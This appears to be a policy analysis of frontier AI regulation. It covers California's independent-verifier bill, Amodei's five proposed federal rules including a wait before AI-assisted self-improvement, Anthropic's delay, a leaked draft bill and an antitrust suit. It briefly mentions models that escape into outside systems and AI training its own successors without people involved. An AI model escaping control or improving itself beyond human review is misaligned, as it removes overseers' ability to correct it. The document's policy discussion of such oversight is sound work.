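ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, sponsored SB 813. Freedman argues that independent verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Experts would establish what a model does, and elected officials would decide how to respond.

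The 737 MAX case illustrates the appeal of having an outside body publish technical findings before the regulator decides. FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts, and they would have had to do so openly if an outside body had already published the findings.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed". His *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* points out that vaccines have become political even though they are safe. He is right that separating the two jobs can't prevent political interference, but it could make interference easier to see.

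Scholl's commercial objection is stronger. Under Fathom's plan, a developer that joins gets partial protection from liability and must obtain a certificate from a licensed verifier. Scholl expects verifiers to apply the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and cost, because anything else is bad business. People buying a building want strict fire inspections because their own property could burn, but some buyers of AI might prefer a company with a lenient verifier. They would bear little of the harm and would take the leniency as a sign that the company was concentrating on features.

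Scholl doesn't expect penalties to correct this. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms because so few are left. Under Clark and Hadfield's theory of regulatory markets, a private regulator could at least impose real penalties on a developer. A verifier under Fathom's plan could only withdraw its certificate, and would lose a paying client by doing so.

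The government could assign verifiers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Scholl replies that this would destroy the competition meant to make verifiers invent better tests. But the Gujarat reform kept a kind of competition by paying auditors more for accurate readings. Paying for accuracy could also work for narrow questions that a second team can check, such as whether a test environment is sealed or a filter blocks the requests it should. It couldn't work for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows which estimates are right.

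California's final law gives developers no protection from liability, so they have less reason to shop for a lenient verifier, the problem Scholl describes. They also have less reason to hire a verifier at all. Compulsory audits like those in Illinois would make them hire one, and Scholl's objection would then apply in full.

### Amodei's five principles

By the end of November, Amodei wanted rules that went well beyond Anthropic's June framework. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a federal law with five elements. The table compares these with what Anthropic was doing voluntarily, and draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and the summary of the essay in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

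| Element | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a new frontier model's training or internal use as well as its release; public disclosure of serious incidents | Assesses risks when it trains and uses models internally |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties; officials could block release, training or internal use | Invites outside tests, but no tester can block a model |
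| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company, for officials or licensed private evaluators | Has given METR this access |
| A wait before self-improvement | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve future ones; an agency could extend this | Plans to try a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | An agency could block models above set levels of capability that lack the required safeguards | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

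Under pacing, an agency would have to show that a model had passed a capability threshold and that its safeguards fell short. The emergency powers in other bills would require it to show that a disaster was imminent. A crossed threshold and inadequate safeguards are both easier to establish than the probability of a catastrophe. Amodei prefers pacing to a cap on computing power.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement, in which no people are involved. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction, and says the wait would give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next. Safety and security work would probably be exempt.

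Some invented figures show how much a wait might slow a developer down. Suppose its current model lets it do research at twice the pace people could manage alone, and a new model raises this to 2.5 times. It finishes a new model every 180 days and keeps using the old one while it waits. With a 14-day wait, it would lose less than 2% of the research it could otherwise have done in those 180 days, and with a 90-day wait it would lose 10%. If it finished a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would lose it 20%, because each model would be out of date by the time it could be used. The wait is meant to work this way, slowing research only a little at today's pace and more as new models come faster.

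These figures also help address the worry that waiting would let Chinese developers catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) argues that 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any American lab's lead, but a developer keeps working while it waits. In the first example, a developer that waits 90 days loses about 18 days of progress every six months, so a six-month lead would last around five years if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. The lead would shrink faster if the new model were a bigger improvement.

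#### What Anthropic's delay shows

Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

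Outsiders can't easily tell a voluntary delay from a missed schedule. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus in late October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but also means that the delay wasn't a new sacrifice when Amodei announced it. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't expect the plan to cost them much, though they may also have been reacting to other parts of the essay, such as its account of how Claude had sped up Anthropic's software development.

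Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants Congress to impose one of 60 to 90 days. The difference isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. But if Amodei thinks the longer wait is the safe one, the difference roughly measures how much safety Anthropic is willing to give up to stay competitive.

#### Liability stays

Amodei and Huang would both leave existing liability in place, but Amodei does not think it is enough. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that companies should be held responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

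This is the negligence rule rather than the strict liability that Weil proposed, and a federal safety standard could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Amodei also wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault. If a criminal used a model in an attack, the court might assign most of the blame to the criminal, who probably couldn't pay. The developer would then have less reason to make misuse harder.

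### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics see the plan as an attempt at regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that regulation aimed at labs with "armies of lawyers" lets established companies write the rules and shut others out. HotAir objects to the evaluators, which it says are legally separate from Anthropic but tied to it by money, friendship and marriage. It argues that compulsory evaluation would therefore put Anthropic's associates inside rival companies.

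Amodei's principles partly answer the objection about evaluators, because officials could do the evaluations themselves or license evaluators with no connection to Anthropic. Few such evaluators exist at present, which is a reason for the government to train some.

Whether the rules would shut out smaller companies depends on which companies they cover. HotAir complains that model legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use and a tenth of California's threshold. That threshold is low, but the June framework also applied only to companies with large revenue or research spending, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an auditor. The complaint would be fair if a bill dropped the revenue or spending requirement.

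Companies that capture a regulator usually want protection, for example from lawsuits or stricter laws elsewhere. Amodei's essay, by contrast, proposes no change to liability and treats federal law as a minimum that states may exceed in most areas.

The draft bill that Anthropic showed to some congressional offices, and that leaked in October, was very different. Critics whom Mowshowitz quotes say it would have replaced most of California's and New York's frontier AI laws. It appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model. The federal government could have blocked a model only if a catastrophe was imminent, by a threshold taken from California law, and the government could show that nothing else would prevent it. The government would not have licensed the auditors. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as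 Anthropic's own framework. New York legislator Alex Bores thought the draft failed this test.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted and that it would revise the section on state laws. He pointed to changes made after the summer's break-ins, under which a court could halt a model's internal use and developers would have to report any model that escaped and got into outside systems. The reporting requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's definition.

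He also defended the high bar for blocking a model, saying it protected against abuse. This worry is reasonable for a company that the Defence Department had threatened over its restrictions on military use. Bullock thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways, but agreed that limiting emergency powers might make sense for someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

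Mowshowitz thinks that officials should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He notes that American workplace safety law, which Cimino had offered as a comparison, already lets the government obtain an emergency court order without first notifying the employer. An order that expired within two weeks unless a judge renewed it would limit the damage a malicious or mistaken official could do. A two-week delay in stopping a model that is out of control could do far more harm than a wrongful two-week halt, which costs a company revenue.

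The draft is better evidence of capture than anything in the essay, but it suggests that Anthropic is trying more to limit its own obligations than to crush its rivals. Bullock says this is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and predicts that the company will keep opposing strong ones. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Legislators can test the prediction and the promise by introducing a bill that contains all five principles and seeing what Anthropic's lobbyists do.

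### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, so companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle that a statute would remove. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between the labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

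The plaintiffs say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The US Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* gives them some support. Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the defence because the antitrust laws don't let an industry argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

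Proving an agreement may be harder. The lawsuit relies heavily on Altman, Musk and Hassabis's public endorsements of Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. It also cites the employees' letter about competitive pressure, but that letter explains why companies might want an agreement without showing that they made one. The companies also did not obviously slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released new models ten days after the essay, and that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and mid-November. Those releases help the companies in court, but they also suggest that the executives' public support for pacing had had little effect by then.

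The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports. They say they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A compulsory waiting period would therefore avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying a law rather than keeping an agreement with its competitors.

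A waiver would be quicker than a statute and could be safe if limited to narrow subjects, such as how to seal a test environment. A waiver for talks about when to release models would be much riskier, because companies could use those talks to protect their profits. Officials could reduce the danger by attending the meetings and publishing what the companies agreed.

### The charge that the proposals are too weak

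Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said, "Nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating." The worked example supports him for the first 60 to 90 days. But the agency could lengthen the wait and block models that lacked the required safeguards, so the law's strength would depend heavily on who ran the agency and how willing they were to use these powers.

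Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that any agency could use them well. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so approving models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The limits of current tests support their claim about what scientists and regulators know. Whether approval would let companies continue dangerously depends on who has the burden of proof when nobody can tell if a model is safe. Most models will get through if the regulator must prove danger, but many will be held back if the developer must prove safety, which would bring the law closer to the ban that Sanders and Casar want.

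Mowshowitz worries about the reports regulators would rely on. He supports compulsory risk assessments but thinks a company could satisfy almost any written requirement without taking it seriously. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy separate. Embedded evaluators could help expose any differences between the two.

Developers also have financial reasons to resist a real pause. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company with bills that large needs new models to keep making sales. The article concludes that Congress should have created a licensing system before letting Anthropic sell shares to the public.

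Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. Only his fear about authoritarian states depends on who else pauses. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company.
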